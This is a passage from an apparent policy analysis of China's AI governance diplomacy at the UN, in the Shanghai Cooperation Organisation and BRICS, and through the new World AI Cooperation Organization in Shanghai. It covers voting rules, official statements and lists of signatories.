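American documents partly support his accusation. CSIS notes that a July 2025 executive order on AI exports aims to keep the United States dominant by getting American technology, standards and governance models adopted worldwide. Washington also leads Pax Silica, a group that had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026 and works on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. But the US government states its competitive aim openly, so these are poor examples of safety being used as a pretext. Export controls are a better example, since Washington defends them on security grounds and they deny chips to Chinese companies. The accusation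 is much weaker against a rule that developers must test their models before release, because a country that accepts the rule can still build and sell models.

### What China has asked the UN to do

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road forum in October 2023. China's Permanent Mission to the UN (2023) forwarded it to the Secretary-General five days after the forum closed, in its *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*. China supports discussions "within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI" at the very end of the text, which the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in English as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023).

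No later Chinese text discussed here makes a more ambitious proposal for the UN, although China committed only to supporting a discussion. The initiative also calls for a risk-based testing and assessment system, but China did not propose that the new institution run it.

China's next step, much narrower, was to draft *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024. Capacity-building means training, equipment and technical help that let poorer countries develop and use AI. The resolution had more than 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Fu thanked the United States for its positive role, then criticised a proposed US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI.

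In the resolution, the Assembly encourages richer states to offer training, joint laboratories and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". It asks UN agencies to help within their existing mandates and resources, so without new money. It also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase China can use to argue against export controls. The Assembly supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN, but in international development cooperation, not AI regulation. It sets no rules for frontier models and excludes military uses.

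China followed up within about two months, when its government and the UN Secretariat held a workshop in Shanghai with representatives of nearly 40 countries, according to a speech by Wang that Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło quote. China then promoted a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. Such groups are informal circles of UN missions that coordinate on a subject and cannot make rules. This one is separate from the later Group of Friends of Global Governance.

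In July 2025, China released an action plan in Shanghai that describes the UN as the "main channel" for helping developing countries bridge the digital divide, according to the full English translation in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The phrase appears in the eleventh of thirteen points, as part of a broader call for a fair system of global digital governance. China also backs two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and an annual dialogue.

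In a separate point of the plan, on safety, China calls for risk testing, emergency response and shared information about threats, but does not assign any of these to the UN. For technical standards, it relies on the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and on two organisations outside the UN. The plan does not include the 2023 idea of a new UN institution to govern AI.

Xi discussed governance in the last of four "observations" in his Shanghai speech on 17 July 2026. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official account, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he called on countries to practise true multilateralism and to "recognize the important role of the United Nations". He wanted them to coordinate their development strategies, rules and technical standards and to form a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date".

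Most of his practical offers bypassed the UN. They included 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and AI application centres with six regional or political groupings, such as the African Union and BRICS. He also welcomed the founding of WAICO, China's new AI organisation in Shanghai.

### "Main channel" and "important role"

Xi's word, "important", is weaker than "main", since many bodies can have an important role at once. But other officials continued to call the UN the main channel after his speech, so his wording doesn't suggest a retreat from the UN. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, had used the phrase for the UN's role in AI governance in April, according to Xinhua's *China supports UN as main channel for global AI governance* (2026). China Daily reported that on 31 July, two weeks after Xi's speech, Fu called the UN "the main channel and the main platform".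 Other officials used "main channel" in August and September.

Xi probably used the milder phrase because he was launching an organisation outside the UN, and calling the UN the main channel would have raised the question of what the new organisation was for. Fu answered that question at his July briefing, saying that WAICO would complement the UN's work. At the same briefing, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said that the UN should remain the "inclusive home" for AI governance.

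The change in what China wants the UN to do seems more significant than the change of adjective. In 2023 China was ready to discuss a UN institution that would govern AI. By 2025 and 2026 it was supporting a panel and a dialogue that the UN had already decided to create, and it had founded its own institution outside the UN.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

A UN advisory body recommended creating both in September 2024, and governments committed to them that month in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote in August 2025, sets out the details and confines both bodies to non-military AI.

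The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any country. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reports two nominees for the United States and one for Saint Kitts and Nevis. The panel reviews existing research and publishes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it cannot inspect laboratories or give orders to companies.

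The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days, open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards. The co-chairs of the second meeting, in New York in May 2027, will also consult governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities. The Assembly can decide whether to continue either body at the session opening later in 2027.

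Neither body can therefore make binding rules, though their work could lead to a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. The Assembly could use the panel's findings and the common understandings to open negotiations, but it has not given either body the task of preparing for them.

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). The panel, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought recommending them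 would politicise the evidence, according to Tanner and colleagues.

Speaking on "Bridging AI Divides", China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, asked countries to uphold the UN as the main channel and to focus on capacity-building, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being "coerced into taking sides". The ministry's summary of his remarks does not mention frontier models or loss of control.

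Tanner and colleagues also summarise a discussion among policy specialists later that month. Several of them thought the Geneva meeting had given developing countries their first real chance to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. One thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions. That would make the UN a main channel in a much weaker sense than Sun's universally accepted rules imply.

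### What the decision rules give China

| Setting | Rule | What China gets | Can the result bind states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | One vote per state | One vote in 193, often with many developing countries on its side | Not on a subject like AI |
| Security Council | Nine of 15 votes, with no permanent member against | A veto, which the United States also has | Yes |
| Talks by consensus | No state objects | The power to block, which every other state also has | Only if states then sign a treaty |

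China has only one of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly, although it has roughly a sixth of the world's people and, on the panel's figures, more large-scale AI computing than any country except the United States. But it often works with the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that issues joint statements with China as "the Group of 77 and China". If the whole bloc voted together, it could pass almost any resolution.

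The bloc does not always vote together. In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the General Assembly approved them by 117 to 2, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Paraguay, which belongs to the bloc, joined the United States in voting no, and 72 states did not vote. The majority also extended far beyond China's supporters. American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes alongside China and Russia, as WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports.

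The General Assembly is a low-risk venue for Beijing because China can win votes there and is not bound if it loses. China's veto protects it just as well in the Security Council, but the United States can veto China's proposals there.

Chinese texts usually ask for consensus, but the English word can stand for two different Chinese terms, both of which appear in the 2023 initiative. 协商一致 is the UN's term for adopting a text when nobody objects, while 广泛共识, "broad consensus", is possible despite a few objections. The ministry's English version calls Xi's 2026 framework "consensus-based", but Sun translates the same passage as "built on broad consensus". If adoption requires that nobody objects, the United States or any other state could block the framework. Most countries could go ahead without the United States if broad consensus is enough, but the rules would then not cover most frontier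 AI.

Beijing's preference for consensus looks defensive, since it protects China from being outvoted, though it gives Washington the same protection. If Beijing wanted to use its support among member states, it would ask for majority votes in the General Assembly.

### Washington's refusal

The most serious practical obstacle is opposition to the venue from the United States, where most frontier developers are based. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In February 2026 an American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

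Kratsios returned to the Council on 23 September 2026, when France held its presidency. He said that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or constrain it with "new global governance structures", and that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). According to CSIS, the Trump administration takes this stance because it expects international bodies to produce burdensome rules and promote values it does not share, and because it worries about Chinese influence in them. In 2025 Kratsios also dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation".

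The US refusal is a change in its own policy as well as a disagreement with China. The United States led a General Assembly resolution on safe AI in March 2024 and supported a Chinese one a few months later. Its refusal is still not total, since it sent an official to speak in Geneva and Kratsios accepts international cooperation on sharing best practices.

Chinese officials reply that the United States is protecting a monopoly. They can also point out that Washington is fairly isolated. At the September meeting, the French and British foreign ministers and the heads of two American companies all wanted stronger public control of AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for common standards for testing models, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

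But Russia, China's closest partner on the Council, did not call for strong international rules either. According to Xinhua, its delegate told the meeting that each state should decide for itself how to keep humans in control of AI, and that any dialogue should rest on consensus among governments.

American isolation strengthens China's claim to legitimacy but does little to make UN governance of AI effective. The General Assembly could adopt an excellent text on frontier AI by 190 votes without affecting OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion among specialists who doubted that the Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models.

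### Influence as a motive

Critics also say that Beijing favours the UN because it expects to do well there. In CSIS's view, the Communist Party sees UN-based governance as a way to blunt American leadership and gain soft power while the United States withdraws. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło argue that one vote per state and the weight of developing countries make the UN a favourable setting for China.

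A study of 794 speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025 describes their language on AI as deliberately ambiguous. Terms such as "fairness" and "people-centred" attract wide support, commit China to no legal standard, and leave out awkward subjects such as surveillance. The speeches show that the language is vague, but they are weaker evidence that the vagueness is deliberate, because most diplomats at the UN speak in general terms and a text for 193 governments tends to be general too.

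The critics are probably right about China's motive, but states generally prefer venues where they have friends, as Washington does with Pax Silica. The motive would matter more if China dropped the UN whenever it became inconvenient, or used its influence to weaken the UN's work on safety. So far, the panel gives little evidence that China is weakening that work. China voted for a body of independent experts, and the panel was frank in its first report about the lag in methods of control.

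### Frontier risks beside development

Chinese diplomats at the UN link AI most often to development. In the same 794 speeches, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło counted 412 overlaps between AI and other themes, of which 40% involved development, 29% governance and 13% security. Security here includes cybersecurity and data protection, so the share for frontier risks must be smaller still. How often themes occur together is a rough guide to priorities, but China's delegate gave the same impression in February 2026 by urging the new scientific panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

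Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing defends this emphasis in *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026). She argues that for many developing countries, uses of AI in health care, farming and education are often more immediate concerns than debates about governing frontier models. The consultations before the Geneva meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, support her argument. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

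China is therefore asking the UN for what most member governments want. This makes its position popular, but it also means a UN agenda that follows the majority may leave little room for frontier safety.

Chinese officials said more about severe risks in 2026. Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. The chair's statement from his Shanghai conference urged countries to strengthen safeguards for frontier models, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). Sun mentioned reports that some models could attack critical infrastructure. In September, Fu asked the Security Council for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency mechanisms, though he had warned in July that too much regulation stifles innovation.

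These statements go well beyond the 2024 resolution, but none of these officials proposed a threshold above which a model would need international review, or named a UN body that would test models or run the emergency response.

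## What the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS do on AI

China puts the UN first in its speeches, but it also works on AI in smaller groups of states. The main regional group is the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), which China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded in June 2001, chiefly to deal with security. India, Pakistan, Iran and Belarus joined later. China, Russia, India and Iran also belong to BRICS, and the United States belongs to neither group.

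The SCO also has two observers and 15 dialogue partners, including Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, according to Fergana's *SCO Leaders Sign 28 Agreements at Bishkek Anniversary Summit* (2026). At the September 2026 summit in Bishkek, the Kyrgyz president said the SCO's members produce about a quarter of the world's economic output, while Vladimir Putin put their share at more than a third. The figures probably differ because one measures output at market exchange rates and the other adjusts it for local prices.

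The SCO added AI to its agenda only recently. Its deputy secretary-general, Oleg Kopylov, called AI one of the organisation's fastest-growing areas of cooperation (China Daily, 2025). Members have since agreed on more AI texts, and the SCO has tried before to bring rules for a new technology to the UN. If Beijing wanted to introduce a rule on frontier AI in a friendly regional body and then spread it, the SCO would be an obvious choice.

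### How the SCO takes decisions

SCO members do not normally vote. Under the Charter that the founders signed in June 2002, a decision passes if no member objects during discussion. The exception is a decision to suspend or expel a member, which that member cannot block. A member with no interest in a project can stay out of it and let the others go ahead.

Each government then carries out the decisions under its own law. The SCO has a small secretariat in Beijing, which mostly organises meetings and prepares documents, and an anti-terrorist office in Tashkent. Neither has the power to enter a data centre, test a company's model or demand records of a training run.

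SCO leaders amended the organisation's Charter in Bishkek on 1 September 2026. They had decided in July 2024 to improve the organisation's work, and their representatives were still discussing the legal changes in May 2026 (SCO, 2026). According to BelTA's *SCO leaders sign documents on cooperation at Bishkek summit* (2026), the amendments made two new security centres permanent bodies, created a category of "SCO Partner" and made English an official language. None of these changes affects the consensus rule or creates a power to inspect. The foreign ministers had reaffirmed the principle of consensus in July 2026 (SCO, 2026).

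One of the new bodies, a centre in Tashkent for countering security threats, could still become relevant to AI. The leaders placed an information security centre under it in the Bishkek Declaration, their main political text of 2026. The information security centre could, for example, pass on warnings about AI-assisted attacks on power grids or banks. But the declaration gives it no role in testing AI models, and Russia was still asking for the Tashkent centre to start work (Vecherny Bishkek, 2026).

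### The AI texts from 2022 to 2026

The science, education and innovation ministries of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's members adopted a detailed programme of cooperation on AI in Samarkand in September 2022. They wanted to use AI to raise living standards and economic growth, and for security and law enforcement. The programme covers joint research, start-ups, investment, training and data for building and testing AI systems. Every joint project needs a separate agreement among the members that want it. On regulation, the ministries promised only to share their experience of writing legal and ethical rules.

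Risk received more attention in July 2024, when SCO leaders declared at their Astana summit that they were ready to work together to prevent AI risks and to make the technology safer, more accountable and more reliable, according to TASS's *SCO countries to work on preventing AI risks*. Because they promised only to be ready to cooperate, it would be hard to show that a member had broken the promise.

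China chaired the SCO the following year, and its officials used the position to promote AI. On 29 May 2025 they presented a plan for a China-SCO AI application cooperation centre, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced China-SCO Construction Plan for the AI Application Cooperation Centre* (2025). CADE's *SCO members invited to join new AI cooperation plan* (2025) lists the centre's aims as training, industrial partnerships and open-source services. In Chengdu in June, members agreed on a road map for AI cooperation.

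On 1 September 2025, at the Tianjin summit, leaders issued a separate statement on AI. It remains the fullest account of what SCO governments want from AI governance. In the Russian text, they undertake to:

- support a central UN role in decisions on AI, and welcome the 2024 General Assembly resolution that China drafted and a 2025 resolution on AI in Central Asia;
- connect their AI infrastructure, and cooperate on applications and investment on a voluntary basis;
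- train specialists together and share research;
- bring their development strategies, regulatory rules and technical standards closer together, while respecting sovereignty;
- keep a balance between development and security in international AI regulation.

In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi asked the whole world to make almost the same commitment on strategies, rules and standards that nine SCO leaders had accepted ten months earlier. The wording may well have originally been China's, but Beijing could at least point out that other governments had already agreed to it.

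Only nine leaders had accepted the statement, as India is missing from the list of states at the top. India did join the broader Tianjin Declaration, as The Tribune's *At Tianjing Summit, India other SCO member countries commit to collaborate on AI* (2025) reported. In the declaration's AI passage, translated in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, the members state that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. They also promise to guard against risks together and to keep improving the "safety, controllability, reliability" of AI, among other qualities. They took note of proposals for two new SCO mechanisms, one on AI and one on frontier technology, without committing to create them.

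A third Tianjin text, on science and innovation, promises joint AI laboratories and demonstration projects in farming, energy, education and health care.

The work in 2026 was more concrete, at least on infrastructure. In April, the heads of the SCO members' digital ministries approved a plan, or "concept", for regional data centres, computing capacity and an AI industry. They described these as essential to "technological sovereignty", which roughly means the ability to run services without depending on foreign technology (SCO, *Meeting of Heads of ICT Agencies and the Artificial Intelligence Forum open*, 2026). Trend's *Bishkek publishes list of documents signed at SCO summit* lists the concept among the documents the leaders signed.

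In a short passage on AI in the Bishkek Declaration, members say that AI must be used safely and responsibly. They say they will not allow anyone to misuse it to deliberately harm people's lives and health, or to damage a state's sovereignty, security or territorial integrity. They stress the importance to these aims of a memorandum of understanding on AI that their governments signed at the same summit.

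Kyrgyzstan, not China, initiated the memorandum. Trend (2026) describes it as a framework for cooperation and reports that a senior Kyrgyz official, Arslan Koichiev, followed it up two weeks later by proposing pilot projects in farming, transport, health care and environmental monitoring. Governments normally use a memorandum of understanding when they do not want to create legal obligations. The Hitavada's *SCO leaders sign Bishkek Declaration marking regional alliance's 25th anniversary summit* (2026) names Prime Minister Narendra Modi among those who signed documents in Bishkek, but does not establish whether India is a party to the memorandum.

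In Bishkek, China offered an international AI application cooperation centre with SCO countries and 100 technology projects over three years, according to CADE's *SCO expands cooperation on AI, computing and information security* (2026). This appears to be the centre that Chinese officials had presented in May 2025. If so, it was still a plan after 15 months, which is slow for AI but not for an international organisation.

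### What the commitments cover

| Kind of commitment | What members have agreed to do | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Train specialists, run joint research, connect infrastructure, build regional data centres | Voluntary projects; a Chinese-led centre; the SCO's network of banks |
| Standards | Bring regulatory rules and technical standards closer together | Dialogue among governments |
| Security | Prevent deliberate misuse of AI against people or states; protect information systems | The 2026 memorandum; an information security plan for 2026–2028 |
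| Frontier risk | Make AI in general safer and more controllable | The 2025 road map |

Most of the detail concerns development. The commitments on frontier risk are the weakest, and they barely count as commitments. In the 2025 statement and the AI passages of the two declarations, the leaders do not distinguish the most capable models from any others. They set no threshold for training, require no test before release, and do not oblige anyone to report a serious incident. Their only plans for computing capacity are to build more of it.

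The word "deliberately" limits the Bishkek Declaration's ban to intentional misuse, so it covers a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital but not a developer that loses control of a model through carelessness. The drafters left out loss of control even though Xi had spoken about keeping AI under human control only six weeks earlier.

In the same declaration, SCO leaders call for a legally binding agreement to prevent an arms race in outer space, and they want to explore creating an international body for biological security. They make no comparable request about AI. This suggests that the vague language on AI is not just the SCO's usual style.

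One innocent explanation is that China is the only member with developers close to the frontier, and the other nine have more to gain from data centres and training than from rules for models they do not build. Abdymen (2026), in the Kyrgyz commentary *Bishkek SCO Summit*, writes that Central Asian countries want to avoid becoming only consumers of technology from elsewhere. A government in that position has little reason to use its influence to press for testing of frontier models. China may also prefer that its neighbours not discuss its companies. The texts are compatible with either explanation or both.

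### The UN and a multipolar world in one sentence

SCO leaders usually endorse the UN and multipolarity in the same sentence. In the Astana Declaration of 2024 and the Tianjin Declaration of 2025, members said they wanted the UN to play its central coordinating role and to build a more representative, democratic and just multipolar world. In their joint communiqué of November 2025, the heads of government referred to a multipolar world "with the United Nations at its core" (以联合国为核心).

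The Bishkek Declaration is clearest on how the UN relates to multipolarity. In it, SCO members say they want to strengthen the UN's role in keeping the peace, achieving sustainable development and building a multipolar world. They thus treat the UN as one means of building multipolarity, much as Beijing does. None of these sentences presents the SCO as a rival place for making global rules.

None of these sentences uses China's adjectives "equal and orderly", however, so the wording is not simply Chinese. Elsewhere in the Bishkek Declaration, members ask that all states participate, decide and benefit equally in global governance, which is close to how Chinese officials talk about AI. They also endorse China's "community with a shared future for mankind" in the same sentence as "one Earth, one family, one future", the theme of India's G20 presidency in 2023. Members seem to reach consensus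 partly by including a phrase from each large member.

The nine leaders of 2025 went beyond general praise for the UN and supported its central role in decisions on AI. They added a qualification about national priorities and domestic rules. In the Russian text, the qualification comes at the end of the clause and might apply only to the two UN resolutions that the leaders were welcoming. In the Geopolitechs translation, it comes first and applies to the whole clause. On the broader reading, a government could support UN decisions on AI and still decline any that conflicted with its own law.

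In *Conflicting views*, a China Daily commentary, the Russian scholars Khodachek and Leksyutina (2026) describe regional platforms like the SCO as complements to the UN that can support experiments in governance, capacity-building and coordination. The record supports them on capacity-building but much less on experiments, since SCO members have yet to try out a rule for AI developers that the UN could copy.

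### BRICS

Unlike the SCO, BRICS has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, so the country holding the chair runs each year's work. Members decide by consensus. They are spread across several continents, so BRICS is more useful than the SCO for showing that a position has support beyond Eurasia.

In July 2025, under Brazil's chairmanship, the leaders of BRICS issued a statement on the global governance of AI. They want governance to reduce risks and meet the needs of all countries, especially those of the Global South. In their view, it must respect sovereignty and operate under both the UN Charter and "national regulatory frameworks". Governments could agree on a common limit for frontier models under that principle, but each would still be responsible for applying it to its own companies.

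India joined this statement two months before it stayed out of the SCO's. Both statements favour the UN, sovereignty and development, so India probably did not object to those ideas. More likely, it objected to the Chinese and Russian initiatives that the SCO statement also welcomed. These were a Chinese capacity-building plan, the Group of Friends that China promotes at the UN, and AI Journey, a conference run by a Russian state bank. The statement named no Indian project. This is an inference from the texts, and other disputes between Delhi and Beijing may have played a part.

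India took over the BRICS chair for 2026, which gave it more control than China over how the group approached AI that year. China can act through its own institutions without holding the chair. Xi told the BRICS summit in Kazan in October 2024 that China had set up a China-BRICS AI development and cooperation centre, which he presented as a way of sharing the benefits of AI. Through this centre, as through the planned SCO centre, China offers cooperation to the other members, but neither centre has authority over developers in any member country, including China.

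### An earlier attempt to take regional rules to the UN

Information security is the closest precedent for moving an SCO text into the UN. Russia began the UN process in 1998, before the SCO existed, by proposing a General Assembly resolution on the subject, which passed without a vote. From 2004, small groups of government experts met to discuss the subject.

In June 2009, the SCO's six members at the time signed a binding agreement on international information security in Yekaterinburg. The threats it listed included information weapons, cybercrime, one country's use of a dominant position in information technology, and the spread of information that harms another state's political system or its moral and cultural life. American and European officials usually speak of cybersecurity, by which they mean protecting networks and data. The SCO governments' concept of information security also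 covered what people read.

In September 2011, the ambassadors of four SCO members (China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan) sent the UN Secretary-General a draft of a voluntary International Code of Conduct for Information Security. States that signed up would promise not to use networks for hostile acts or to spread information weapons. They would also cooperate in curbing information that incited terrorism, secession or extremism, or that undermined another country's stability. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan later co-sponsored the draft.

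A state can easily send a text to the UN, but persuading other states to adopt it is difficult. The Secretary-General circulates the text to all members as a General Assembly document, which gives it a reference number but does not imply approval. Russia's ambassador sent an entire summit declaration this way in July 2019 (SCO's *Bishkek Declaration of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's Heads of State* (2019)), and China, acting alone, sent its AI initiative in October 2023.

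The United States and its allies thought the code would help governments justify censorship, and they preferred to apply existing international law to cyberspace. In January 2015, all six sponsors submitted a revised draft. They removed the term "information weapons" and softened the passage on harmful information. They also added a promise not to use technology to interfere in other states' internal affairs, and asked that all states have the same role in governing the internet. The General Assembly never adopted either draft.

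The rules that states did accept came from a group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Later in 2015, the group agreed on 11 voluntary norms, such as not damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. It only took note of the SCO members' code. A successor group failed to agree on a report in 2017.

Russia then proposed a working group on information security, open to every UN member, rather than a set of rules. The General Assembly approved the group in December 2018 by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions. The United States and most of its European allies voted against it. The United States obtained another, smaller expert group the same month, and the two ran in parallel. American diplomats still took part in the open group and joined the consensus on its report in 2021. In July 2025, a second open group agreed, again by consensus,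 to create a permanent UN mechanism.

Russia and its partners therefore got the venue they wanted. The discussion was once limited to groups of 15 to 25 experts and is now open to all 193 UN members. But they did not get agreement on the content, and in the Bishkek Declaration of September 2026, SCO leaders were still supporting work at the UN on a voluntary code acceptable to everyone, 15 years after the first draft.

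It is unclear how much the SCO contributed to this success. The organisation gave the code six sponsors and a shared vocabulary, but Russia had been pursuing the subject for a decade before the Yekaterinburg agreement. The 2018 vote probably depended more on the many developing countries that had never had a place in the expert groups. Russia also led the push for the UN convention against cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. SCO leaders meeting in Bishkek urged states to ratify it. The convention binds the states that ratify it, but it grew out of a separate Russian proposal and covers crime and police cooperation, not how states themselves may use technology.

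This precedent is less encouraging for AI than it first appears, because its main achievement was a forum open to all states, and AI already has one in the UN's Global Dialogue. An SCO text on frontier models would have to start by trying to turn a forum into rules, which is about where the code of conduct stalled.

It was also slow. Seven years passed between the first draft of the code and the vote for an open working group, and another seven before states agreed on a permanent mechanism. Given how fast the UN's scientific panel found AI agents to be improving, a rule that took this long would come far too late.

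Western governments disliked the code largely because of its approach to speech. An AI text might face less resistance on that point, because a rule on testing whether a model can help build biological weapons would not raise the same problem. But the drafters would have to keep the text narrow. The Bishkek language about AI that damages a state's "sovereignty" could cover a chatbot that criticises a government, and would probably revive the objection.

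### India, Russia and the missing American developers

The SCO sometimes goes ahead without a member that disagrees. India was absent from the 2025 AI statement, but the other nine leaders still issued it in the organisation's name. Similarly, in the Bishkek Declaration, eight members reaffirm their support for China's Belt and Road Initiative and India does not. In 2025 Modi described India's priorities for the SCO as security, connectivity and opportunity, according to PMIndia's *PM participates in the 25th SCO Summit in Tianjin, China* (2025). India is willing to cooperate in the SCO, but does not treat it as a way to advance Chinese proposals.

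A member that opts out of a joint laboratory does it little harm, but one that opts out of a limit on training could do much more, since developers could rent computing power there. Such a limit would therefore need every member's agreement in practice as well as under the Charter, and any member could demand changes or refuse. Abdymen accepts that the members' different political systems, economic interests and foreign policies make consensus difficult on some sensitive issues. He would judge the Bishkek summit by the number of projects that follow rather than by its 28 documents.

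Russia also has its own aims. In Bishkek it pressed for the new security centres to open and for a single partner status to replace the existing categories. It wants each state to decide for itself how to keep humans in control of AI, so it might sponsor a declaration on responsible AI but still refuse to let foreign inspectors see how a model was trained. China could expect Russia to support a text on sovereignty, but it would be unwise to count on Russian support for verification.

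The most basic limit is still that the United States belongs to neither group. A strict rule from the SCO or BRICS would restrict Chinese companies but not their American competitors, so Beijing has a good reason not to propose one there.

SCO sponsorship could even make a text harder for Washington to accept. Russia and Iran would be among the sponsors, and the United States resisted an information security code from much the same group of governments. The members insist that the SCO is not a bloc, and in Bishkek they again rejected "bloc-based and confrontational methods" (Teslova, 2026). If China wanted American agreement, it might still do better to settle the main terms with Washington first and then bring them to the SCO.

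The SCO could help at that later stage. Its members could write an agreed rule into their national laws, pass on warnings through the new information security centre, and train officials in countries with few specialists. Ten governments sponsoring the rule at the UN would also be a fair start, especially if India were one of them.

Some members want to build up this practical side. Pakistan, which has taken over the chair, proposed a framework for "sovereign" AI infrastructure and governance, according to CADE. Uzbekistan's president, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, suggested a shared collection of multilingual data and offered to host an SCO forum on AI in Tashkent in 2027. He also wants the SCO to partner with WAICO. Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in July, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation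 Organization* (2026).

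## The World AI Cooperation Organization and the dispute over its purpose

China has more influence over the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) than over any other venue for governing AI. The Chinese government proposed it, hosts it in Shanghai and keeps the official copy of its founding agreement. Chinese officials present it as a way to help developing countries and support the UN. Critics expect Beijing to use it to gather votes and spread Chinese standards. If they are right, governments may increasingly settle their AI positions in Shanghai before taking them to the UN.

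### From proposal to signature

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, when he opened the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). He gave few details. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that Ma Zhaoxu of the Foreign Ministry said the body would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, and that any willing government could join. Xi promoted the idea at the APEC summit in South Korea that November.

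Chinese officials said in June 2026 that they were speeding up preparations for the World AI Cooperation Organization. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described the plan as a major step in practising multilateralism and a response to the Global South's call to close the gap in digital technology.

Governments signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, just under a year after Li's speech, which is very fast for a new intergovernmental organisation. Wang Yi signed for China, and the other signatories included deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. The conference that opened the next day drew official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's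 *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Many of the governments represented there had not signed the agreement.

### Members and absentees

Twenty-nine states, including China, signed on the first day. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists 29 names, with China among them, in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Tatar-inform, a Russian news agency, also counts Russia, China and 27 others. Some news reports described 29 countries signing an agreement "with China", which could suggest a total of 30.

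Eight more states signed two weeks later. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total had reached 38 by November.

| Region | Signatories by early August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Asia (including Russia) | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
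| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Europe | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

SESEC cites a Chinese government-linked centre's estimate that these 37 states have nearly half the world's people and territory. China alone accounts for more than a third of that population.

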